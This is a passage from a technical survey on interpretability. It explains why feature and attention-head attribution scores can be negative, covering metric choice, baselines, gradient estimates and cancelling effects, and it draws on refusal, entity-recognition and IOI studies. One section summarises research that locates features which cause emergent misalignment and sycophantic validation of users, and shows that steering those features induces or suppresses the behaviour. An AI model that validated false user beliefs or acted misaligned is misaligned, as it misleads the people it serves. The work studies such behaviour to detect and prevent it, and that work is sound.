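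A hazardous subject alone may not produce the effect. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects with no stated intent. Both models chose the right letter about as often on questions they refused in open-ended form as on the others.

### From a negative attention effect to a negative attribution score

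The figure of 3.4 standard deviations describes a contribution to attention scores, not an attribution score for the model's answer, which the Anthropic study does not give. The mechanism and the steering results suggest that the refusal feature would score negatively on the right option's logit minus the wrong option's.

The inference is fairly safe because the feature moves attention away from the option that helps the metric most, which gives a negative first-order effect under the covariance formula. In the invented example, if full attention to the right option would add 3 to the logit difference and full attention to the wrong one would subtract 3, the head contributes 0 with the refusal feature and 2.28 without it, so the feature's score is −2.28.

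The steering results give a rough estimate of the feature's score in the real model. With accuracy as the metric and negative steering in place of removal, the score is 48.1 − 93, or about −45 percentage points. An exact ablation score could differ, because steering can push the feature's activation below zero.

A researcher studying how the model withholds answers from harmful users might choose the opposite metric, the wrong option's logit minus the right one's. The same feature would then have a positive score of the same size.

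The score could also change sign under the same metric. If the harm activation on the wrong option rose to 5 in the example, the refusal feature would lower the right option's attention score by 3 and the wrong option's by 5. The head would contribute 2.89 to the logit difference with the feature and 2.28 without it, so the feature's score would be +0.61. The interaction between the refusal and harm features would still be negative, but it would now mainly suppress attention to the wrong option.

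### Features that mark a name as unfamiliar

The refusal feature acts on the query side, at the position that attends. A feature can also act on the key side by making its own token attract less attention. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in how models recall facts about a name.

"Do I Know This Entity?" asked models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a name as known if the model gave at least two facts correctly, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. It then looked for SAE features active on the last token of unknown names but not of known ones, or the reverse, across all four categories. For example, the best "unknown entity" feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the altered film title "20 Angry Men", and a "known entity" feature is active on "LeBron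 James".

In Gemma 2 2B, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads attend to that token from the end of the prompt and extract facts. Two of these later heads, 18.5 and 20.3, matter across all the categories. For "Kawhi Leonard", head 18.5 promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and head 20.3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

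Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown entity" direction to the residual stream at the last token of known names. Attention to the names fell, especially in the heads that extract facts. Adding the "known entity" direction to unknown names raised attention. To check that this was not a general effect of adding a vector, they compared each feature with ten random SAE features over 100 prompts, averaging the change in attention over all later heads. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a significant difference in the expected direction.

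| Model | "Known entity" feature raises attention | "Unknown entity" feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception in Gemma 2 9B may reflect the choice of feature, because the second-ranked "unknown entity" feature passed nine of the ten tests.

These results show that adding an individual feature can reduce attention to a token. They are weaker evidence about how much the model's answer depends on that change in attention, because the edit altered the whole residual stream at the name. It could also have changed what heads copied from the name and what later MLP layers computed there. Editing only the key input would separate these effects, as the query-only edit did in the harm study.

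The sign of the attribution score is also uncertain. Adding the "unknown entity" feature to a known name should reduce support for the right fact. But the feature is normally inactive on known names, so removing it there changes nothing and its attribution score is zero. The feature is active on unknown names, where the model has little correct information to extract. By reducing attention, it might prevent the model from copying a wrong fact, which would give it a positive score.

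### Steering beyond a feature's usual range

Ferrando and colleagues also strengthened the feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. The model then declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced such refusals.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering and confirmed its strong effect. They then asked whether the feature's ordinary values do the same. They took matched questions about known and unknown names, which the model declines to answer at average rates $R_{\text{known}}$ and $R_{\text{unknown}}$. On each known-name question, they then gave the feature the value it has on the matching unknown-name question, and measured the new rate, $R_{\text{swap}}$. Their test is how much of the difference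 between the two kinds of question this swap reproduces:

$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{R_{\text{swap}} - R_{\text{known}}}{R_{\text{unknown}} - R_{\text{known}}} .$$

A result of 1 would mean the feature's ordinary value is enough to reproduce the difference. Che and Li found that it reproduces only a small fraction of it. The model declined more often only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range.

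The test could detect an effect, because a separately fitted refusal direction did change behaviour at its natural values. The result doesn't rule out a role for the feature, since other components may carry the same information. Che and Li measured refusals, not attention, so their work doesn't show whether the feature lowers attention at its ordinary values. Ferrando and colleagues used a smaller vector in their attention tests on the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the length they used to produce refusals, but they still added it artificially to names that rarely activate the feature.

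### Attention to the same name can hurt early in training and help later

The heads in the two feature studies carry useful information from the token they attend to. When a head suppresses that token instead, redirecting its attention has the opposite effect. The clearest evidence of this contrast between heads comes from Dahiya and Blondin's study of training, which found that Pythia models first copy the repeated name on IOI and later learn to suppress it.

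In the fully trained models, the main suppressing head gives the second "John" 93 per cent of its attention at 160 million parameters, 34 per cent at 410 million and 53 per cent at 1 billion. In each model, the head lowers the logit for "John". Replacing the head's output with an average reduces the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 respectively, so the head has a positive score in all three models.

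In the 160-million-parameter model, this head's attention to the second "John" rose from 0.9 per cent at step 2,000 to 85 per cent at step 3,000, as performance began to recover. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the head's output by 16 at step 2,000, the model still preferred the right name on only 36.3 per cent of prompts, so the early head was not just a weak version of the later one.

The contribution of earlier parts of the model also changed sign. The table reverses the sign of the published effects on the logit difference, so that each is original minus replaced.

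| Model and part replaced | Score early in training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, residual stream at the second "John", layers 3–5 | −0.95 | +4.12 |
| OLMo-1B, residual stream at the second "John", layers 4–7 | −0.04 | +5.14 |
| GPT-2, first training run, output of the first MLP layer | −1.12 | +4.08 |
| GPT-2, second training run, output of the first MLP layer | −1.47 | +4.61 |
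| GPT-2, first training run, head that later suppresses "John" | about 0 | +1.93 |
| GPT-2, second training run, head that later suppresses "John" | about 0 | +1.51 |

For the Pythia model in the first row, a random vector of the same length gave scores of −0.92 and +4.13, almost the same as an activation from a prompt without the repetition. The effect therefore comes from disrupting the information at the second "John", whatever replaces it. But the residual stream at that token holds many features, and this experiment cannot show which ones matter.

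A feature that draws attention to "John" should have a negative score when it acts through a copying head and a positive one when it acts through the later suppressing head. This follows from what the heads write, but Dahiya and Blondin did not identify such a feature. The nearest evidence concerns the whole first MLP layer. In the trained Pythia models, they replaced that layer's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name. The suppressing head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93 to 68 per cent, from 34 to 16, and from 53 to 28, so information about the repetition helps determine where the head attends. None of the effect came through the direct connection from that layer to the head, so intermediate components must pass the information on.

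They also tested whether the copying heads limit the damage through how they divide their attention between the two mentions of "John". They replaced the actual division with an equal one and measured the correct name's logit minus the higher of the logits for "John" and an unrelated third name. In all seven settings, the two divisions gave results within 0.02 of each other on average, which is little evidence of a learned correction.

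Dahiya and Blondin fitted a single direction to separate repeated names from unrepeated ones at the second mention. They used the 160-million-parameter model at step 2,000, when it still preferred the wrong name. Subtracting one unit of the direction lowered accuracy from 31.7 to 29.0 per cent, and subtracting four lowered it to 23.0 per cent. Accuracy should have risen if the direction caused the error. The logit difference also fell, from −0.75 to −0.86 and then to −1.07. Random directions and a direction fitted to shuffled labels had little effect. The direction therefore seems to help the right name slightly, even though the copying heads and the residual stream at the second mention both have negative scores.

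## How the choice of metric creates, hides or reverses a negative score

Reversing a metric reverses the sign of a score, as it would for the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sign can also change between two metrics that both seem to measure success at the same task, because a feature usually changes many logits together and each metric combines those changes differently. We therefore can't interpret a negative sign without knowing both the feature and the metric.

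### One feature with scores of both signs

Suppose that, without a certain feature, a model gives "Mary" a logit of 5 and "John" a logit of 3. All other tokens together have a softmax weight of $e^6$. The feature adds 2 to Mary's logit and 3 to John's, and leaves the others alone. The logit difference falls from 2 to 1, so the feature's score is −1. Mary's probability, however, more than doubles:

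$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^3+e^6} \approx 0.26 \quad\text{without the feature,}\qquad \frac{e^7}{e^7+e^6+e^6} \approx 0.58 \quad\text{with it.}$$

The feature raises the probability of both names and lowers that of the rest of the vocabulary. John's probability rises proportionally more, from 4 to 21 per cent, so the ratio of Mary's probability to John's falls even though "Mary" becomes a more likely output. A feature that predicts a name, with some preference for the repeated one, could have this effect.

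| Metric | Without the feature | With the feature | Score | What gives a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | 2 | 1 | −1 | Mary gains on John |
| Mary's logit | 5 | 7 | +2 | Mary's logit rises, even if every other logit rises as much |
| Mary's log-probability | −1.35 | −0.55 | +0.80 | Mary gains on the vocabulary as a whole |
| Mary's probability | 0.26 | 0.58 | +0.32 | the same, but small probabilities count for little |
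| Mary's probability minus John's | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.14 | Mary's lead in probability grows |
| Whether Mary ranks above John (1 or 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | the order of the two names changes in Mary's favour |
| KL divergence from the intact model's output | 0.59 | 0 | size 0.59, no useful sign | does not apply |

The reason for the disagreement is easiest to see for a feature with a small effect. If it adds $c_k$ to the logit of token $k$, and $p_k$ is that token's probability, the scores are approximately

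$$\text{logit difference: } c_{\text{Mary}} - c_{\text{John}}, \qquad \text{log-probability: } c_{\text{Mary}} - \sum_k p_k c_k .$$

The logit difference compares Mary's gain with that of one rival, while the log-probability compares it with an average over the whole vocabulary.

The score for probability is the log-probability score multiplied by $p_{\text{Mary}}$, so the two always have the same sign on a single prompt. Their averages over several prompts can have opposite signs. If a feature raises the right answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.011 to 0.001 on another, its average score is +0.045 in probability and −1.11 in log-probability.

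### The comparison token can decide the sign

A feature that adds 2 to both names' logits scores zero on the logit difference. In the example, it would still raise Mary's probability from 26 to 67 per cent. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count this insensitivity as an advantage. A head that raises the logits of all names matters to the model's output, but they argue that it shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit, which selects between two names. But the zero would mislead someone who wanted to know why the model produced a name at all.

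The score also depends on which rival name the metric uses. The feature in the example scores −1 when the comparison is with "John", but +2 when it is with a third name that the feature doesn't affect.

In a multiple-choice question, the right answer can be compared with several wrong ones. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) studies how a persona in the prompt, such as "good student" or "Asian student", changes the answers of small language models. Its metric is the change in the right letter's logit minus the change in the mean logit of all four options. Poonia and Jain chose this metric because some components help the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, which the right letter's logit alone would not show.

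Suppose the right answer is A and a feature adds 2 to the logit for A, 3 to B and nothing to C or D. The feature scores −1 if the metric compares A with B alone, but 2 − 1.25 = +0.75 if it compares A with the mean of all four. Poonia and Jain use the second metric, which equals three quarters of the average logit difference between the right letter and the three wrong ones, so a feature can favour one wrong letter over the right one and still score positively. They found eight heads with a high positive effect and four with a high negative effect in Llama 3.2 1B. A negative effect on this metric does not show which wrong letter gained, or whether all three did.

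Researchers analysing a model's failures often use a metric that subtracts the right answer from the wrong one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the logit of a wrong token minus that of a right alternative to the words of the prompt, so a negative score means support for the right token. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without any commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score, as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B. The lack of such a score in the smaller model was the sign of its failure.

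Tan and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the comparison token. For each of 12 failures, they tried three other plausible comparison tokens. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens with the largest positive scores stayed the same. This suggests that the input tokens that most strongly supported the wrong token were fairly stable, but it doesn't show how stable the negative scores were.

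### How support for an answer can lower its probability

In the worked example, the feature raises Mary's probability because, without the feature, tokens other than the two names hold most of the probability. If those tokens had a total weight of only $e^3$, the same additions of 2 and 3 would lower Mary's probability from 79 to 72 per cent. The feature would then have a negative score on Mary's probability even though it adds to Mary's logit.

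Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, prove a general condition for this result. Their features are parts of an image and their models are image classifiers, but the algebra applies to any model that ends in a softmax. Let $\xi_k$ be the amount that a feature adds to the logit of class $k$. They call the feature a weak positive contributor to class $y$ if

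$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \mathbb{E}_{k \neq y}\big[e^{\xi_k}\big].$$

The expectation covers every class except $y$ and weights each by its probability without the feature, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The first inequality means that the feature raises the logit of $y$. The second means that the increase is too small to match the overall change in the other classes' logits. The theorem is that every weak positive contributor has a negative score on the softmax probability of $y$.

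The proof is short. If $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ without the feature, adding the feature multiplies the probability of $y$ by

$$\frac{e^{\xi_y}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\xi_k}} .$$

The probability falls when this ratio is below 1, that is, when $e^{\xi_y}$ is smaller than the weighted average in the denominator. That average includes class $y$, but removing it and rescaling the other weights cannot change which side is larger, which gives the second inequality.

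| Total weight of tokens other than the names | $e^{\xi_{\text{Mary}}}$ | Expected $e^{\xi}$ over the alternatives | Effect on Mary's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^6$ | 7.4 | 1.9 | rises from 26% to 58% |
| $e^3$ | 7.4 | 10.5 | falls from 79% to 72% |

In the second row, "John" accounts for half of the probability of the alternatives, so the feature adds an average of only 1.5 to their logits, less than the 2 it adds to Mary's. Its score is still negative because the exponential gives extra weight to the large increase in John's logit. The sign of a feature's score on probability can therefore change between prompts even when its effect on each logit stays the same.

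The theorem assumes that an experimenter can remove a feature perfectly, and it doesn't show how often weak positive contributors occur. Cai and colleagues use it to explain an odd result in tests of attribution methods. In one standard test, experimenters delete the highest-scoring parts of each image, retrain the classifier and treat a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the scores were good. This leaves the parts with negative scores in place, and they can still reveal the class. In an illustration with 90 per cent of each image removed, deleting parts by the absolute size of their scores reduced accuracy more than deleting them by signed score, and left it 6 per cent lower than random deletion did. A large negative score can therefore belong to evidence highly informative about the right class.

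### Why probability can hide negative heads

Zhang and Nanda found a different problem with probability as a metric when they looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. They put one head's clean output into a corrupted run and scored the head by the change in the metric, which has the same sign as present minus removed. The corruption changed the second "John" to "Mary", but they still treated "Mary" as the right answer. Over 500 prompts, they counted a head as detected if its score was more than two standard deviations from the mean for all heads.

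Logit difference and KL divergence both detected the two known negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. Probability missed head 11.10, which scored −0.022 and so fell short of the −0.027 threshold. On the corrupted prompts, the correct name from the original prompt had an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no head could have an average score below −0.03, and a negative head had to remove nearly all of that probability to pass the threshold.

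Other ways of corrupting the prompt support this explanation:

| Change to the prompt | Average probability of the original right name | Negative heads detected with probability | Negative heads detected with logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 0.03 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Random noise added to the second "John" | 0.13 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All three names become unrelated names | 0.0005 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

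The third change made the right name so unlikely that a negative head could hardly lower its probability any further. Zhang and Nanda conclude that probability cannot detect negative components whenever the corruption brings the right answer's probability close to zero. They generally recommend against using probability as the metric.

An ablation that starts from the clean prompt has the opposite limit. Removing a harmful feature can raise the right answer's probability to at most 1. If that answer already has a probability of 0.99, no feature can score below −0.01, even if removing it would raise the logit difference by several units. Probability scores will therefore include few large negative values on prompts the model answers confidently.

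The metric also affects where the important components seem to be. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which they had corrupted by swapping in another landmark. The total effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

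### KL divergence measures change without direction

The copy-suppression study compared GPT-2 Small's outputs before and after an edit using KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary and so captures effects that a logit difference between two names misses. In an ordinary ablation, however, the divergence from the intact model's output starts at zero and cannot fall when a feature is removed. It increases whether the feature was helpful or harmful, so the sign of the change doesn't distinguish the two.

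The divergence also causes a problem for attribution patching. Syed and colleagues point out that it is at its minimum, zero, on the intact run, so its gradient there is zero in every direction and the first-order estimate would give every component a score of zero. They used task-specific metrics such as logit difference instead.

A score based on KL divergence can have a meaningful sign if it is the difference between two divergences. Zhang and Nanda subtracted the divergence between the clean and patched outputs from the divergence between the clean and corrupted outputs. A positive result means that restoring the component brought the output closer to the clean one. The score measures similarity to the intact model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

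Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used another signed version. They wanted to know which components carry the effect of a steering vector that makes a model refuse requests or comply with them. With ordinary KL divergence, a component could seem important for moving the output away from both the steered and the unsteered behaviour. Their directional version, for an output distribution $P$, is

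$$m = D\big(P_{\text{unsteered}} \,\|\, P\big) - D\big(P_{\text{steered}} \,\|\, P\big).$$

It rises as the output moves away from the unsteered distribution and towards the steered one. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ in the run being scored, the formula simplifies to

$$m = \text{constant} + \sum_k \big(P_{\text{steered}}(k) - P_{\text{unsteered}}(k)\big)\, z_k ,$$

because the softmax normalisation cancels out. Directional KL is therefore a logit difference spread over the whole vocabulary, in which each token counts in proportion to how much steering changes its probability. In Gemma 2 2B, Cheng and colleagues found that circuits chosen with this metric reproduced the steering effect about as well as circuits chosen with the ordinary logit difference.

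### Why researchers still explore with the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend calculating several metrics, because agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one result. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. The logit difference is also the default metric in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits.

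Their main reason is that components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to Mary's lead, whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probability, since adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference also shows contributions too small to change the model's answer, which accuracy misses. This matters in exploratory work, where researchers test components one at a time and many contribute a little. For a final check of a proposed circuit, accuracy may be what they want to know.

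Log-probability doesn't require choosing a rival answer, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it barely changes once the right answer is nearly certain. It also doesn't distinguish a component that raises the right answer's logit from one that lowers the logits of other strong candidates, though these two effects may come from different mechanisms.

The logit difference can produce misleading negative scores. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it may rise because the right answer's logit has risen or because the wrong answer's has fallen. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually prefers the wrong answer, so any edit that damages the model and makes its output more uniform will seem to help. The same problem arises when features are ablated on prompts that the model gets wrong. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", but John's logit is 3 higher, and removing a feature disrupts the model enough to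 make the two logits equal. The feature's score, which is the logit difference before ablation minus the difference after, is −3 − 0 = −3, even if the feature had no particular connection with "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. If removing a feature only takes away support for "John", the log-probability of "Mary" should rise. If it falls, the removal has damaged the prediction more widely. When Zhou and colleagues disabled late attention, their models' scores on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. Such damage cannot fully explain these gains, because choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50 per cent.

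The metric can also change what researchers conclude about a whole circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeated the search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small under thousands of combinations of published settings, and summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and which layers mattered. Among the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit, 73.2 per cent of pairs led to different statements. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced this to 59.4 per cent, while fixing the ablation method, the setting with the next largest effect, reduced it to 70.1 per cent. Part of the metric's influence may come from selection, since one of the four metrics supplied 52 per cent of the circuits that met the size rule. Mahale compared circuits, not the signs of individual components, and tested one model on one task.

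Metrics don't always disagree this much. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that KL divergence and similarity to an internal vector highlighted the same heads and neurons on an instruction-following task in Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work on IOI in which different combinations of metric and corruption detect different parts of the known circuit, and none recovers all of it.

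### Comparing whole completions

A logit difference requires a suitable comparison token, and ordinary text often doesn't provide one. Tan and colleagues required a token that would put the model's answer back on a correct path. They excluded between 37 and 68 per cent of failures on their four benchmarks because they couldn't find such a token.

The method that Dupre la Tour and Mossing published in December 2025 compares whole completions instead. For two completions of the same prompt, one with an unwanted behaviour ($C$) and one without it ($C'$), they subtract a feature's attribution to the second from its attribution to the first. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both completions. At one prompt token, the difference is therefore

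$$\Delta_i = \big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\;\Big(d_i \cdot \nabla_a\big[\log P(C) - \log P(C')\big]\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector in a middle layer, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. This is then averaged over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of completions. Like the logit difference, the result is zero for a feature that makes both completions more likely by the same amount, so much of what the two completions share, such as grammar and subject, should cancel.

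Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to the model trained on inaccurate health information and to a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For the second model, they used 148 pairs of completions. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest positive differences. They subtracted each feature's direction from the misaligned model's activations. In a separate test, they added it to an aligned model's activations. GPT-5 graded the new completions.

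Many of the selected features could reduce the unwanted behaviour in the first test or cause it in the second. The researchers compared them with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned and aligned models. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature came first in both rankings. It is most active on heated political writing, and its direction is close to those of words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to the aligned model produced a 53 per cent increase in misalignment in one study and a 40 per cent increase in undesirable validation in the other. No other feature in either group increased these behaviours more. These results are good evidence that large positive differences identify features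 that can influence the behaviour. But steering adds a chosen amount of a feature, so the percentages do not measure how much the feature contributed to the original completions.

Because they selected only the largest positive values, the negative end of the ranking remains unexamined. It could contain features that protect against the behaviour, but the formula allows two routes to either sign:

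| Completion that the feature's direction favours | Activation compared with its average | Sign of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| unwanted | higher | positive |
| unwanted | lower | negative |
| acceptable | higher | negative |
| acceptable | lower | positive |

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from the same month, shows that protective features exist. The researchers examined the 1,000 features whose activations fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening some of these features made misaligned models behave well again. The most effective was the feature whose activation had fallen most, which is especially active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought both the misalignment score and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Many of the best protective features caused only limited misalignment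 when the researchers suppressed them in the original model.

OpenAI found these features through changes in activation, so their attribution signs are unknown. A protective feature that is still more active than its average would have a negative difference. If fine-tuning had pushed it below its average, it would have a positive difference and could appear in the same list as the features that promote misalignment.

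## Negative scores caused by the baseline, the linear estimate or later compensation

Even after researchers have settled on a metric, a negative score can result from how they measure the feature's effect. They have to choose what replaces the feature, they often estimate the effect from a gradient, and later layers may change their output once the feature is gone. Only the gradient estimate can be strictly wrong, because it approximates a number that another run of the model would give exactly. The choice of replacement and the change in later layers can produce a correct score that readers misinterpret.

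### Zero, average and resampled baselines

The baseline is the value that replaces a feature's activation. A score can be negative simply because the baseline is higher than the original activation. Suppose a feature supports the right answer and adds 1 to the metric for each unit of activation. Its activation is 2 on the prompt in question, 3 on average over the task's prompts, and 5 on a second prompt.

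| Baseline | Replacement value | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +2 | the effect of the whole activation |
| Average | 3 | −1 | the effect of being below the usual level |
| Resampled from the second prompt | 5 | −3 | the effect of the difference between the two prompts |

The feature supports the right answer in all three rows. The negative scores only mean that it gives less support here than usual, or less than on the second prompt.

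When the baseline is a feature's average activation, even a feature that always supports the right answer can score negatively on some prompts. Differences from an average add up to zero, so if each unit of activation has the same effect on every prompt, the feature's scores also add up to zero over the prompts used to compute the average. If the feature's activation varies across those prompts, some of its scores must be negative.

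The score also depends on which texts go into the average. If an SAE feature has an activation of 5 on 1 per cent of tokens and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.05, so an average baseline is almost the same as a zero baseline. If the average covers only task prompts on which the feature is always active, it could be close to 5, and most of the feature's effect would disappear from the score.

The choice of baseline can matter more for attention heads, because a head's output is rarely close to zero and setting it to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state. In 2026, an independent researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated token. They then removed the layer's heads one at a time to see which drove the feature. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, but replacing the output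 with its average over the same prompts raised the activation by 7 per cent. With the feature's activation as the metric, the head's score is clearly positive against the zero baseline and slightly negative against the average.

This case covers one head and one feature in one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The researcher did not test resampled outputs, and the metric was an internal activation, not the model's answer. When the researcher removed head 6, a different feature in the same SAE fell by about 30 per cent with either baseline. The case shows that changing the baseline can reverse a score's sign, but not how often this happens.

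Conclusions about whole circuits may be less sensitive to the choice of baseline. Arora and colleagues scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using first a paired prompt and then zero as the baseline. With either baseline, they needed far fewer MLP neurons than MLP outputs to reproduce the model's behaviour. This result is about circuit size and provides little evidence about the signs of individual neurons' scores.

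### How the linear estimate goes wrong

Attribution patching assumes that the metric has a constant slope between the original activation and the baseline. If the slope varies, the estimate is usually too large or too small, but it can have the wrong sign only if the metric rises over part of that range and falls over another. For example, if the metric only falls as the activation moves from the baseline to its original value, the slope is never positive, so the estimate can't be positive either.

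When attention is saturated, an estimate can have the right sign but the wrong size. The two-token head in the earlier example adds 3 to the logit difference if it attends fully to "Mary" and subtracts 3 if it attends fully to "John". Without the feature, it divides its attention equally. The more the feature adds to John's attention score, the lower the head's contribution, so every estimate is negative. But once "John" has nearly all the attention, a small change in its attention score has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero.

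| Feature adds to John's attention score | Exact score | Gradient with the feature present | Gradient with the feature absent | Integrated gradients, ten points | Softmax recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.28 | −1.26 | −3.00 | −2.37 | −2.28 |
| 6 | −2.99 | −0.09 | −9.00 | −3.43 | −2.99 |

The gradient from the run that includes the feature gives the more harmful feature an estimate of smaller magnitude, −0.09 compared with −1.26. A researcher who kept only the features with the largest estimates would probably discard it. The gradient from the run without the feature overestimates the effect, giving −9.00 although the head's contribution can't change by more than 6.

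Integrated gradients comes much closer, but ten points are still few for such a sharp curve. The table uses Marks and colleagues' points, which include the baseline and stop one step before the original activation. Arora and colleagues leave out the baseline and include the original activation, which gives −2.54 in the second row.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, propose a correction for saturation. They recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it:

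$$\hat A = \sum_k (a_k - a_k')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k} ,$$

where $a_k$ and $a_k'$ are the attention weights before and after the replacement. This is exact in the two-token example because the logit difference is linear in the weights. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for a city's country, the correction removed many cases in which attribution patching had badly underrated a head's query or key.

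The correction applies directly to a head's queries and keys. An SAE feature affects those through the residual stream, so correcting the feature's score requires recomputing the softmax for each connection from the feature to a head. Kramár and colleagues describe how to do this for connections between components, though it takes more compute.

### When effects nearly cancel

The linear estimate can have the wrong sign when a feature has opposing effects. Suppose a feature with activation $r$ directly adds $3r$ to the logit difference, and a later layer subtracts $r^2$ in response. At $r = 2$, the exact score is $6 - 4 = +2$. The slope there is $3 - 2r = -1$, so attribution patching gives $-1 \times 2 = -2$. The signs differ because the logit difference rises until $r = 1.5$ and then falls, but at $r = 2$ it is still higher than at $r = 0$. Integrated gradients with ten points gives +2.4,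 which has the correct sign.

Much smaller errors can reverse the score's sign if the two effects almost cancel. With a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, the exact score is +0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent changes the estimated score to −0.045.

Kramár and colleagues are mainly concerned that such cancellation hides important components. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the size of the resulting estimates:

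$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat A_{\text{without layer } \ell}\big| .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. In the example with $r = 2$, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of +6, so the feature no longer looks unimportant. The method needs one backward pass for each layer.

Three neurons examined in Pythia-12B were ranked far too low by ordinary attribution patching and much better by GradDrop. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. This supports cancellation between direct and indirect effects as the cause of their low rankings. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

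GradDrop averages absolute values, so its result has no sign. AtP* combines GradDrop with the softmax correction, so it can help find a strongly negative component but can't show that the component is negative. Kramár and colleagues recommend using AtP* as a first filter, then applying exact patching to the highest-ranked components, which recovers the sign. They tested how well AtP* ranks components, not how well it estimates the size of each effect.

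### Relevance patching and neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with relevance patching on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept those with the highest scores, and replaced everything else with averages on 40 new pairs. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for a similar result and used ten backward passes instead of one.

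Relevance patching treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. For the SiLU activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, it holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed at its value between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature sets the input of one SiLU unit to −2, removing the feature sets the input to 0, and the unit's output adds directly to the logit difference. The feature's exact score is $-2 \times 0.119 = -0.24$. Attribution patching uses the slope of SiLU at −2, which is slightly negative, and so gives +0.18. Relevance patching gives the exact score.

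Relevance patching isn't always the better estimate. If the original input is −3 and the replacement is −1, the exact score is +0.13. Relevance patching gives −0.09, while the ordinary gradient has the right sign.

The method also freezes attention weights and normalisation scales. Like other methods that freeze attention, it can miss a feature that redirects attention or give that feature's score the wrong sign. The result depends on which run supplies the frozen weights. Arora and colleagues calculate their coefficients on the original prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the corrupted one.

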